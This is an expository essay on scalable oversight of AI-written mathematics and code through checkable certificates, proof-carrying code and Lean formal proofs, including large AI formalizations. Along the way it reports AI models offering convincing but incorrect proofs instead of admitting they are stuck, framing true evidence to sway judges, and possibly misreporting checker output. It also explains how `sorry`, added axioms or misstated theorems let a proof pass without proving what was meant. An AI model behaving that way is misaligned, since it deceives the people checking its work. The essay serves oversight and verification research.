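# Machine-checkable proofs and signed execution traces as oversight of AI-written mathematics and code

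## What does it mean for an answer to carry its own proof?

Machine-checkable evidence is data that comes with an answer and lets a simple program confirm the answer by fixed rules. It can be as short as a pair of numbers or as long as a formal proof with many thousands of steps. Mathematicians and programmers relied on it long before AI, but it has drawn new attention because AI models now write mathematics and software faster than people can read it, and some of that work is too difficult for most readers. Someone who receives a proof with an answer still has to trust the program that checks the proof and know exactly what it checked, but doesn't have to trust the person or AI that produced the answer and proof.

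Factoring a large number is about the simplest case. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents n for which, he believed, 2^n − 1 is prime. According to Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, it took until 1883 for anyone to spot a mistake in the list. The exponent 67 turned out to be another. The American mathematician F. N. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, gave the factors:

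2^67 − 1 = 147573952589676412927 = 193707721 × 761838257287

Finding the factors took Cole a lot of work. He searched the first sixteen million natural numbers for a divisor and found none. He then looked for two squares whose difference is 2^67 − 1, using remainders modulo small primes to rule out candidates, and arrived at 381015982504² − 380822274783². The difference of the two roots is the smaller factor and their sum is the larger. According to the biography *Frank Nelson Cole*, a computer can now do this in a few seconds. A patient person can confirm the factors by hand with one multiplication, and the result doesn't depend on who found them or how.

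The *prover* is whoever produces the answer and the evidence for it, here Cole. The *certificate* is the evidence, here the pair of factors. The *checker* is a program, or a person following fixed rules, that accepts or rejects the certificate. Here it multiplies the two numbers, compares the product with 2^67 − 1, and checks that both factors are greater than 1. Without that last test, the checker would accept 1 × 147573952589676412927, and it would accept any prime as composite in the same way.

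A checker with that gap would lack *soundness*, which means never accepting evidence for a false claim. Some checkers run random tests and are sound only up to a small, stated probability of error. *Completeness* means that every true claim of the relevant kind has evidence the checker accepts. Completeness holds here because every composite number has a pair of factors greater than 1.

The *specification* is the precise statement of what the evidence must establish: there are whole numbers a and b, both greater than 1, with ab = 2^67 − 1. Cole was writing about prime factors, but this specification does not require a and b to be prime, and the multiplication does not show that either of his factors is. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted check to mean what it should. It contains the checker, the machine or person doing the arithmetic, and the specification,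 but not Cole.

Of the two properties, the person receiving an answer mostly needs soundness. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, illustrate this with a program that decides whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. The program outputs such a colouring if one exists, and otherwise a closed loop with an odd number of links. Colours would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible with an odd number of links. A user who understands this can accept a no answer without knowing why every network that can't be coloured this way contains such a loop. If the checker rejects, either the answer or the certificate was bad, and the user discards both.

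### A certificate for primes

The claim "this number is prime" has no such evident certificate, since a list of failed divisions is as long as the search itself. Cole instead relied on his own computation for 2^61 − 1, having found an earlier proof that it is prime "hardly satisfactory". His paper also mentions that Édouard Lucas, whose primality test yields no factors, had announced that both 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were composite. Lucas was right about 2^67 − 1, but 2^89 − 1 is prime. A reader in 1903 could tell which announcement was correct only by working on the numbers afresh.

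*Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (Pratt, 1975) gives a certificate for primes based on an old fact about remainders. A number p is prime exactly when there is a number x whose successive powers, divided by p, leave all p − 1 nonzero remainders before repeating. To prove that x has this property, it is enough to check that x^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 and that x^((p−1)/q) does not, for each prime q that divides p − 1. (If a smaller power of x had already left remainder 1, at least one of the x^((p−1)/q) would too.) The certificate therefore lists x, the prime factors of p − 1, and a certificate for each of those primes, down to 2.

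For p = 47, take x = 5. Here p − 1 = 46 = 2 × 23, and the powers 5^46, 5^23 and 5^2 leave remainders 1, 46 and 25, as required. The factor 23 must then be certified in the same way, which requires certifying 11, then 5, then 2. Pratt proved that the whole certificate needs at most about 4 log₂ p lines, so a 300-digit prime needs at most about 4,000. Building the certificate can be hard because it requires factoring p − 1, but checking it takes only multiplication and remainders.

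In *Pratt's Primality Certificates*, Wimmer and Noschinski (2013) later proved the soundness and completeness of Pratt's system in Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs mechanically). An efficient primality test that needs no certificate now exists, so Pratt's remark that nobody knew an efficient test is out of date. According to Wikipedia, though, running that test takes more computation than checking one of Pratt's certificates.

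### Reviewers who judge plausibility

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI work that people can no longer evaluate directly. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, ask how a weak verifier can check the outputs of a more powerful system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, which concerned how best to use limited human supervision during training.

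The usual remedy is review by a person or another AI model. A reviewer who cannot redo the work judges it by whether it looks right, which is a poor test of AI output because, as *Automation and Validation* puts it, such output is "plausible by construction". A model that is correct nine times in ten is very useful to someone who can identify the wrong answers, but much less useful to everyone else.

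Mathematics offers fairly direct evidence of how review goes wrong. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts and seven AI judges grade more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, also graded too generously and sometimes rewarded persuasive language with no sound argument behind it.

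In a smaller test from *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 attempted proofs of two hard problems from the US mathematical olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven. Its accuracy was about 85%, yet every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither giving it a correct solution for comparison nor taking a majority vote over five judgements fixed the problem.

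These judges are about a year old, and newer ones presumably err less. But the models that write the proofs have improved too, and nothing guarantees that the judges will stay ahead. Judges also can't rely on these models to disclose when they are stuck. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test on research-level problems, found that models almost never did so and instead offered convincing but incorrect proofs. A model can also mislead a judge without stating anything false, because, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out, the framing of true evidence can shape what a judge concludes from it.

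None of this affects the multiplication. A more capable prover may find the factors sooner, but neither skill nor framing can make a wrong pair correct. Computer scientists built the same idea into the definition of an interactive proof, in which a checker questions a prover, usually with some randomness. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced such proofs in 1985 in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* and allowed the checker only a very small chance of being fooled. Guan and colleagues prove that in their recent protocol a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power, and repetition can lower that figure. The guarantee requires, among other conditions, that the checker be able to reset the prover's memory, but it does not require any limit on the prover's intelligence.

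All of this depends on the checker being sound. If the checker has a bug, a cleverer prover is more likely to find it. The prover's ability also matters in many cryptographic proof systems, which are sound only against provers that cannot solve certain hard mathematical problems. Guan and colleagues avoid cryptography partly because AI is now making it less safe to assume that such problems are too hard to solve.

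AI has already produced a result much like Cole's. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a map given by polynomials has a Jacobian determinant (roughly, the factor by which it stretches volume near each point) that is a nonzero constant, then the map has a polynomial inverse. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. One can confirm such a counterexample without judging Claude Fable's reliability, by differentiating the polynomials, computing the determinant and showing that the map has no inverse, for instance by finding two points that it sends to the same place. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the same day as the announcement, gives a check in the proof assistant Isabelle, and others posted checks that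 day in Lean, another proof assistant.

Even when a machine checks the proof, people still have to read the statement it proves. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The proof runs to hundreds of pages but the statement is short, so a reader who leaves the proof to a checker only has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Miranda thinks scalable oversight should look like this. Comparing the statements is much less work than checking the proof, but a wrong statement with a valid proof can do more harm than no proof.

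### Code that arrives with a proof

In software the idea took a clear form at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, asked how an operating system could run a stranger's machine code inside its kernel, the core of the system, where one stray write to memory can do serious damage. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the theory more fully in 1997. The procedure has four steps:

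1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which lays down what memory the code may read and write, and what the code may assume when it starts.
2. The supplier derives from the program a logical formula which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The supplier proves the formula and ships the proof with the machine code.
3. The receiver derives the formula again, from the code that actually arrived, and checks that the enclosed proof establishes it.
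4. If the proof passes, the receiver runs the code at full speed, with no further safety checks.

The receiver derives the formula from the code it received, so attaching a proof of a different program doesn't help a cheat get unsafe code accepted. Altering the code in transit will almost always change the formula, and the old proof will then fail. An altered program can pass only if it also obeys the policy, in which case it is safe to run.

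Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants to see. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions. The proof checker was about five pages of C code and checked each filter once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times faster than equivalents that the kernel interpreted and checked for safety as they ran. Producing a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no human help. Necula and Lee acknowledged that producing proofs was the hard part. For a routine with a loop, they had to write by hand the condition that stays true on every pass.

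The receiver must trust the checker and the safety policy, including the rules that turn code into a formula, but need not trust the supplier or the supplier's compiler and theorem prover. The policy for the filters covered memory access and termination but placed no condition on the result, so a useless filter that discarded every packet would have passed as safe.

### Properties and histories

As an alternative to proofs, Necula and Lee considered having a trusted compiler attach a digital signature (data made with a secret key, which shows who vouched for the code). They expected signatures to be quicker to check than proofs, but they objected that a signature establishes where code came from and can be put on an unsafe program as easily as on a safe one. Necula adds that the scheme relies on personal authority, and that trusted people can make mistakes or act in bad faith, so the compilers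 they write can be faulty or malicious.

Some evidence proves that an answer has a property, such as that these factors multiply to this number or that this program stays within its memory. Other evidence, including signatures, records how an answer came about: which model ran, what steps it took, who approved the output. Such a record establishes that the answer is correct only if the procedure never yields a wrong answer and ran as recorded. An accurate record of Lucas's work on 2^89 − 1, signed and dated, would have recorded a mistake. If it had listed every step, a reader could have found the mistake, but only by redoing the calculation. Similarly, a log may accurately show that an AI agent ran its tests and obtained a second model's approval, and the code may still be wrong.

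A proof that an answer is right also doesn't show how it was found. Nobody can work out from the two factors of 2^67 − 1 how Cole found them. In a well-known story, which Pratt repeats, Cole spent "three years of Sundays" on the search, then convinced his audience in 1903 without a word by doing the arithmetic at the blackboard. Corry doubts the story. Its only source is the mathematician Eric Temple Bell, whose anecdotes historians tend to distrust, and Cole's published text contains much more than two calculations. The factors multiply to 2^67 − 1 whether or not the story is true, but its truth would matter to someone asking about Cole's conduct. People ask similar questions about AI systems, such as whether a model copied its answer from a leaked solution or used a computer without permission. A proof that the answer is right can't settle these questions, which require a record of what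 the model did.

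## How does a proof assistant check a mathematical proof, and how much AI mathematics has passed?

Most theorems have no certificate as short as a pair of factors. The evidence for them is a proof, but mathematicians write proofs for each other and leave out steps a trained reader can fill in. A proof written for a proof assistant includes every step, so it can serve as the certificate.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) calls Lean the most popular of these systems among mathematicians. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code. Anyone writing a new proof can cite a Mathlib theorem instead of proving it again.

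### Statements as types

Programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers (7) and text ("seven"). If a program tries to halve "seven", a type checker rejects it before it runs. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a *term* (an expression) of that type. The statement 2 + 2 = 4 has a term, while 2 + 2 = 5 has none, even though it is a valid type and Lean will compile a file that contains it. To check a proof, Lean computes the term's type and compares it with the statement.

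Each way of building a statement has a matching way of building a proof:

- A proof of "A and B" is a pair, made up of a proof of A and a proof of B.
- A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "every number has property P" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof that n has P.
- A proof of "some number has property P" is a particular number together with a proof that it has P.

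Cole's factorization fits the last rule. He gave the numbers, and the multiplication proved that they had the required property.

Mathematicians used to set theory lose little by working this way. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner showing that standard set theory can be encoded in the kind of type theory Lean uses. A version of the type theory can also be encoded in set theory, with extra axioms about very large sets.

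Lean's *kernel* is the part that compares the types. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes it as a small trusted component that must check every proof before it counts. The rest of Lean can contain mistakes without letting a false theorem through, as long as the kernel is sound and people look at the right statement.

### A small proof in full

The sum of two even numbers is even. On paper the proof takes a line: if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n). An AI model asked for a Lean proof might write this:

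```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

By definition, a natural number n is even when n = 2 × k for some k. The theorem takes two numbers a and b, a proof `ha` that a is even, and a proof `hb` that b is even. Its conclusion, after the last colon of the statement, is that a + b is even. Everything after `:=` is the proof.

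The word `by` introduces *tactics*, which are commands that build a proof step by step. The two `obtain` lines unpack the assumptions into a number m with a proof `hm` that a = 2 × m, and a number n with a proof `hn` that b = 2 × n. The last line gives m + n as the number whose double is a + b. To prove this, the `rw` tactic replaces a with 2 × m and b with 2 × n, then multiplies out 2 × (m + n), which makes both sides of the equation the same.

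The kernel does not run any of these commands. Tactics are programs that produce a term, and only the finished term goes to the kernel. The term that Lean assembles from this script is rather wordy, but someone could write one by hand that does the same job:

```
fun a b ha hb =>
  Exists.elim ha (fun m hm =>
    Exists.elim hb (fun n hn =>
      Exists.intro (m + n)
        (Eq.trans (congr (congrArg Nat.add hm) hn)
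                  (Eq.symm (Nat.mul_add 2 m n)))))
```

The kernel works through it from the outside in:

1. The term is a function of two numbers and two proofs, as the statement requires. Whatever it returns must be a proof that a + b is even.
2. Unfolding the definition, `ha` is a proof that some k satisfies a = 2 × k. The rule `Exists.elim` therefore allows the rest of the term to use a number m and a proof `hm` of a = 2 × m. The same goes for `hb`, n and `hn`.
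3. `Exists.intro (m + n)` names m + n as the number sought. The next part of the term must then have the type a + b = 2 × (m + n).
4. The expression with `congr` combines `hm` and `hn` into a proof of a + b = 2 × m + 2 × n. The library theorem `Nat.mul_add` gives 2 × (m + n) = 2 × m + 2 × n, `Eq.symm` turns that equation round, and `Eq.trans` joins the two. The result has exactly the type that step 3 demanded, so the kernel accepts.

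If the model had given m × n instead of m + n, step 3 would have required a proof of a + b = 2 × (m × n). The term would still have proved a + b = 2 × (m + n), so the kernel would have rejected it. `Nat.mul_add` has its own term, which the kernel checks by the same rules. That term depends on others, down to the definitions of number, addition and multiplication.

A tactic can search through thousands of possibilities, and a bug in it will at worst produce a term that the kernel rejects. The kernel also rejects an AI model's invalid proofs, so the model can guess a proof, read Lean's error messages, and guess again.

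*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) tested this loop on open problems. Its best agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures drawn from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic agent that only alternated between writing Lean and checking it solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones, so the best agent's search strategies mostly saved money.

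### Gaps and axioms

A Lean file can compile without proving what it seems to prove. The usual reason is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. People often use it legitimately, such as to sketch a long argument and fill in the parts later. Lean prints a warning but still compiles the file. `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement.

An axiom is a term that the kernel accepts without proof, and authors can declare new ones. Someone could declare an axiom whose type is the Riemann hypothesis and then "prove" the hypothesis in one line. To find out, a reader adds a line to the file:

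```
#print axioms even_add_even
```

Lean then lists every axiom on which the proof depends, including those that enter through other theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses at most three:

- `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` applies when someone decides to treat related objects as the same, as a clock does with 1 and 13. It guarantees that related objects really do become equal.
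- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. With its help Lean users can prove that every statement is either true or false.

If `sorryAx` or an unfamiliar name appears in the list, the proof has a gap or an extra assumption. The list can't reveal a bad definition, though. If the model had defined `IsEven` so that every number counts as even, the theorem would have passed with no unusual axioms, and only someone reading the definition would have noticed.

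### From work-years to days

Until recently, people had to write these proofs by hand. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, and led the project to formalize the proof. He says the formal proof took about 20 work-years and came to some 500,000 lines.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and some solutions took the system up to three days, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

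*Autoformalization* is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. According to Hales, it became practical in 2026. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. still needed people to step in whenever its AI got stuck on the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are. In January 2026, Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks, covering large parts of a standard textbook. In March, Math Inc. formalized the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, and in May, a group at Meta formalized much of 26 textbooks.

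Ordinary researchers have begun using AI to formalize their papers in Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes learning in February that language models might be able to formalize whole research papers. Within a month, he had two of his papers in Lean, and more than a dozen others in his research community have since done the same. Taylor says he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, but about ten hours of class taught him enough to check confidently that the AI had formalized his papers correctly. That is much less training than he would have needed to write the Lean proofs himself, and less than most mathematicians would have guessed a couple of years ago.

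### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Two months into checking an earlier version, a reviewer had asked a question that exposed a gap, and Wiles took a year to repair it. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a community project to formalize the proof in Lean, a job that people expected to take years.

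A team of agents running Anthropic's model Claude finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, from August 7 to August 17, 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* counts 29,511 theorems in the final proof and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and otherwise gave only encouragement and occasional opinions on priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

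The agents followed a published account of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another one. The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. A platform called Prove2Me helped by keeping a shared graph of theorem statements and their dependencies.

The graph uses the separation between statements and proofs. An agent can use a theorem that another agent has yet to prove, and the kernel checks the complete chain at the end. A false intermediate statement can't be proved, so it can't corrupt the final theorem, but the work that relied on it may be wasted. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early.

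The excerpts Anthropic published from the agents' reasoning contain errors and guesses that would not reassure a referee. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned proof after accepting a colleague's correction that the coefficients of certain series could have unbounded denominators. On the eighth, an agent misremembered a number, then changed its mind when it noticed that a formula didn't fit. Elsewhere, Claude guessed at several versions of what Wiles assumed about the prime 5 before finding an argument that worked. People also do mathematics this way, but they don't usually publish their notes. These errors don't affect the result, because the kernel checked the final terms.

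The finished proof has no `sorry` and depends only on the three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel called nanoda accepted it. Another tool, comparator, confirmed that the proved theorem is the same as Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard compiled the code himself and agreed that it proves the theorem from the axioms of mathematics alone. The model generated about six billion tokens (word fragments) to produce the proof.

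Mathematicians already believed this theorem, however, and many of them had read its proof. The formalization confirmed the proof but didn't have to settle an open question.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

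Fewer than half of the papers came with Lean code, but the published counts differ. Leech and colleagues report that 42% had a complete Lean certificate. In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard writes that "around 45%" had some Lean code. He also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, which would make up 40% of the release if each belonged to a different paper. The figures may differ partly because they count different things, since one formalization can serve several papers on the same problem. They also depend on the date of the count, because OpenAI said it would add formalizations as it obtained them.

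More importantly, the Lean code for around 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena post. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard points out that OpenAI never claimed otherwise and suspects that it released whatever it had. Excluding these leaves about 250, or roughly a third of the papers. So the "complete" in Leech and colleagues' figure may be generous, at least if they were counting papers.

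OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues count 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at the frontier.

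Three withdrawals are too few to support a comparison of error rates. But a sign error in a Lean proof would not pass the kernel's check, because the kernel compares types, and an equation with the wrong sign is a different type from the one the next step requires. The papers without Lean code are probably also a worse sample to begin with, because an AI that tries to formalize a false result will get stuck. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could have issues.

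The results with Lean code include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known problems in theoretical computer science. A unique game is a puzzle in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values. Each constraint links two variables, and each value of one allows exactly one value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints from puzzles in which every assignment fails nearly all of them. This means that a fast method for telling them apart would yield fast methods for a huge range of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

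*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the website of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, summarizes the proof. For any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, the proof shows how to convert any instance of 3SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas, into a unique game in polynomial time. If the formula has a solution, some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the game's constraints. If it has none, no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ. The catalogue marks the result as formalized in Lean, but the mark applies to a whole family of papers, including separate ones on the Max-Cut and Vertex Cover problems, so anyone who wants to rely on one of them has to check which theorem the Lean code states.

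That is much harder for some results than for others. The same release contains a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for tricks. A reader of the Unique Games statement also has to check its definitions of a polynomial-time conversion and a unique game. In November Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on many of the OpenAI results, though he had no reason to expect failures.

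### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the zeta function determine how evenly the primes are spread. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all of them have real part 1/2, except the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports his explanation for not releasing a paper, which was that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

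There was no paper, so mathematicians had only the Lean code to examine. Eight days earlier, Buzzard's post had listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean: whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release.

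The statement was the easiest part, because Mathlib already contained it and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a Lean function must return one for every input. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.

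Volunteers wrote a separate "challenge" file to check whether the code proved that statement and not a similar-looking one. The file imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found them identical. This comparison rules out an altered definition hidden under a familiar name in the seventeen million lines of code, without anyone having to read them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked that all 8,322 Mathlib files used in the build matched the official ones byte for byte, as he records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His axiom listing showed only the three standard axioms.

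Only the kernel remained to be checked. The volunteers exported the proof as bare terms, which can't run code on the machine that checks them, and gave it to Lean's official kernel and several other checkers written by different people in different programming languages. All of them accepted it. Two of the other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs of their own soundness, so a bug in Lean's official kernel would not be enough to explain the result.

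Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of models that wrote the proof. So did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, whose separate check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also passed. An AI that operates the checker could in principle misreport its output. But Sutherland posted the exported proof with the commands for checking it, Rubinstein posted his scripts, and many people have compiled the code themselves, so an AI would have to deceive all of them in the same way. The proof is correct, and the evidence for it is better than for most published theorems.

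The proof is harder to understand than to check. Rubinstein's guide to the argument, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not prove outright. According to Torres, on the day of Alpöge's release the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page attempted proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Another expert had already spent months on the draft, but within about eight hours readers had written to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find.

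### What checking costs

Compiling a large Lean proof takes a powerful computer, because Lean has to rerun every tactic, including any searches, before the kernel receives the terms to check. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his own computer ran out of memory. He succeeded only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his system, because compiling a Lean file can run programs hidden in it.

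Checking an exported proof takes much less computation, because the search is over and only the terms remain to be checked. The Riemann export is about 62 GB unpacked. In Sutherland's runs, nanoda checked it in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, while con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads and needs about 50 GB of memory. Lean's own kernel, which runs on a single thread, had not finished when Sutherland reported the results that evening.

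A few checkers failed to verify the proof at first, but these were failures of completeness, not soundness. Lean4lean hit its default step limit in five of the 175,187 files, then passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions.

On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein ran the new proof through comparator and six kernels, including the slow single-threaded ones, in five hours.

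## Does the checked statement say what was meant?

Lean's kernel takes a formal statement and a term, and accepts if the term proves the statement. It can't check whether the formal statement matches the conjecture someone had in mind or the sentence printed in a paper, because neither is part of its input. A person or another program has to make that comparison, and the program's verdict would not carry the kernel's guarantee.

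People had settled the formal statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis before the Lean proofs of August and November 2026. But an AI that translates a whole paper writes the statements as well as the proofs, and a mistake in a statement can make it much easier to prove.

### Two wrong statements

Buzzard's Xena post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles without errors. In words, it reads: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n is not equal to c^n. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the two sides are equal, so the Lean statement is false. A correct version adds the condition that a, b and c are positive.

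People usually discover this kind of mistake when they try to prove the statement, because a false statement has no proof. The mistake is more dangerous when an AI may either prove or disprove a conjecture. The AI could then announce a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the kernel would accept it because the misstated version is false.

A mistake can also turn a hard claim into an easy one. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Someone might write it like this:

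```
def TwinPrimes : Prop :=
  ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧
    p > N ∧ q > N ∧ p ≠ q ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4
```

The twin prime conjecture can be stated as the claim that, for every N, there are two different primes p and q above N such that (p − q)² is at most 4. This is correct on paper, because two different primes above 2 satisfy the inequality only if they differ by exactly 2. But when Lean subtracts natural numbers it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Any two different primes above N therefore satisfy the Lean version if p is the smaller one. For N = 100, the primes 101 and 1009 work, because Lean computes 101 − 1009 as 0. The Lean statement thus follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and a proof of a few lines would pass the kernel with no `sorry` and no unusual axioms.

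Subtraction has to return a value here, just as Lean's zeta function does at 1. Mathlib has many such defaults. The inverse of a non-invertible matrix is the zero matrix, and the least element of an empty set of natural numbers is 0. Experts know these conventions and find them convenient, but a translator who forgets one can change the meaning of a theorem.

### How often translations go wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 227 statements from four university textbooks and asked them to translate the statements into Lean without proving them. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and if two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. The best of the eight systems was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. It produced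 198 statements that compiled (87.2%), but the judges accepted 131 (57.7%).

Three human reviewers then examined the 67 statements that compiled but that the judges rejected. By majority vote, they found real errors in 54 and considered the other 13 faithful, so about a fifth of the rejections were mistakes. The judges' approvals were more reliable. An expert scored 70 of them and agreed with 67.

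One of the 54 errors came from a default value. The textbook states that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of the zero matrix as the zero matrix itself, so in the Lean version the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10.

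On average, access to Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points but raised the share that the judges accepted by only 27, widening the gap between the two. An agent that keeps editing until the errors stop can end up with a statement that compiles but doesn't say what was meant. When agents had this access, the judges accepted 83% of the statements that took one or two steps and only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24.

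Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote statements that compiled in 94% and 96% of cases. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements from each, compared with 21% when it graded its own attempts written without tools. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review the 54 rejections. The review classified only four as translation errors and attributed the rest to the judge, to defects in the textbook statements, or to both.

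Those four are probably an undercount. Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, the review had missed about one in six errors in human-labelled examples, and nobody reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted. Still, the judge was clearly inconsistent, since in nine cases it gave different grades to two translations that Lean proved equivalent.

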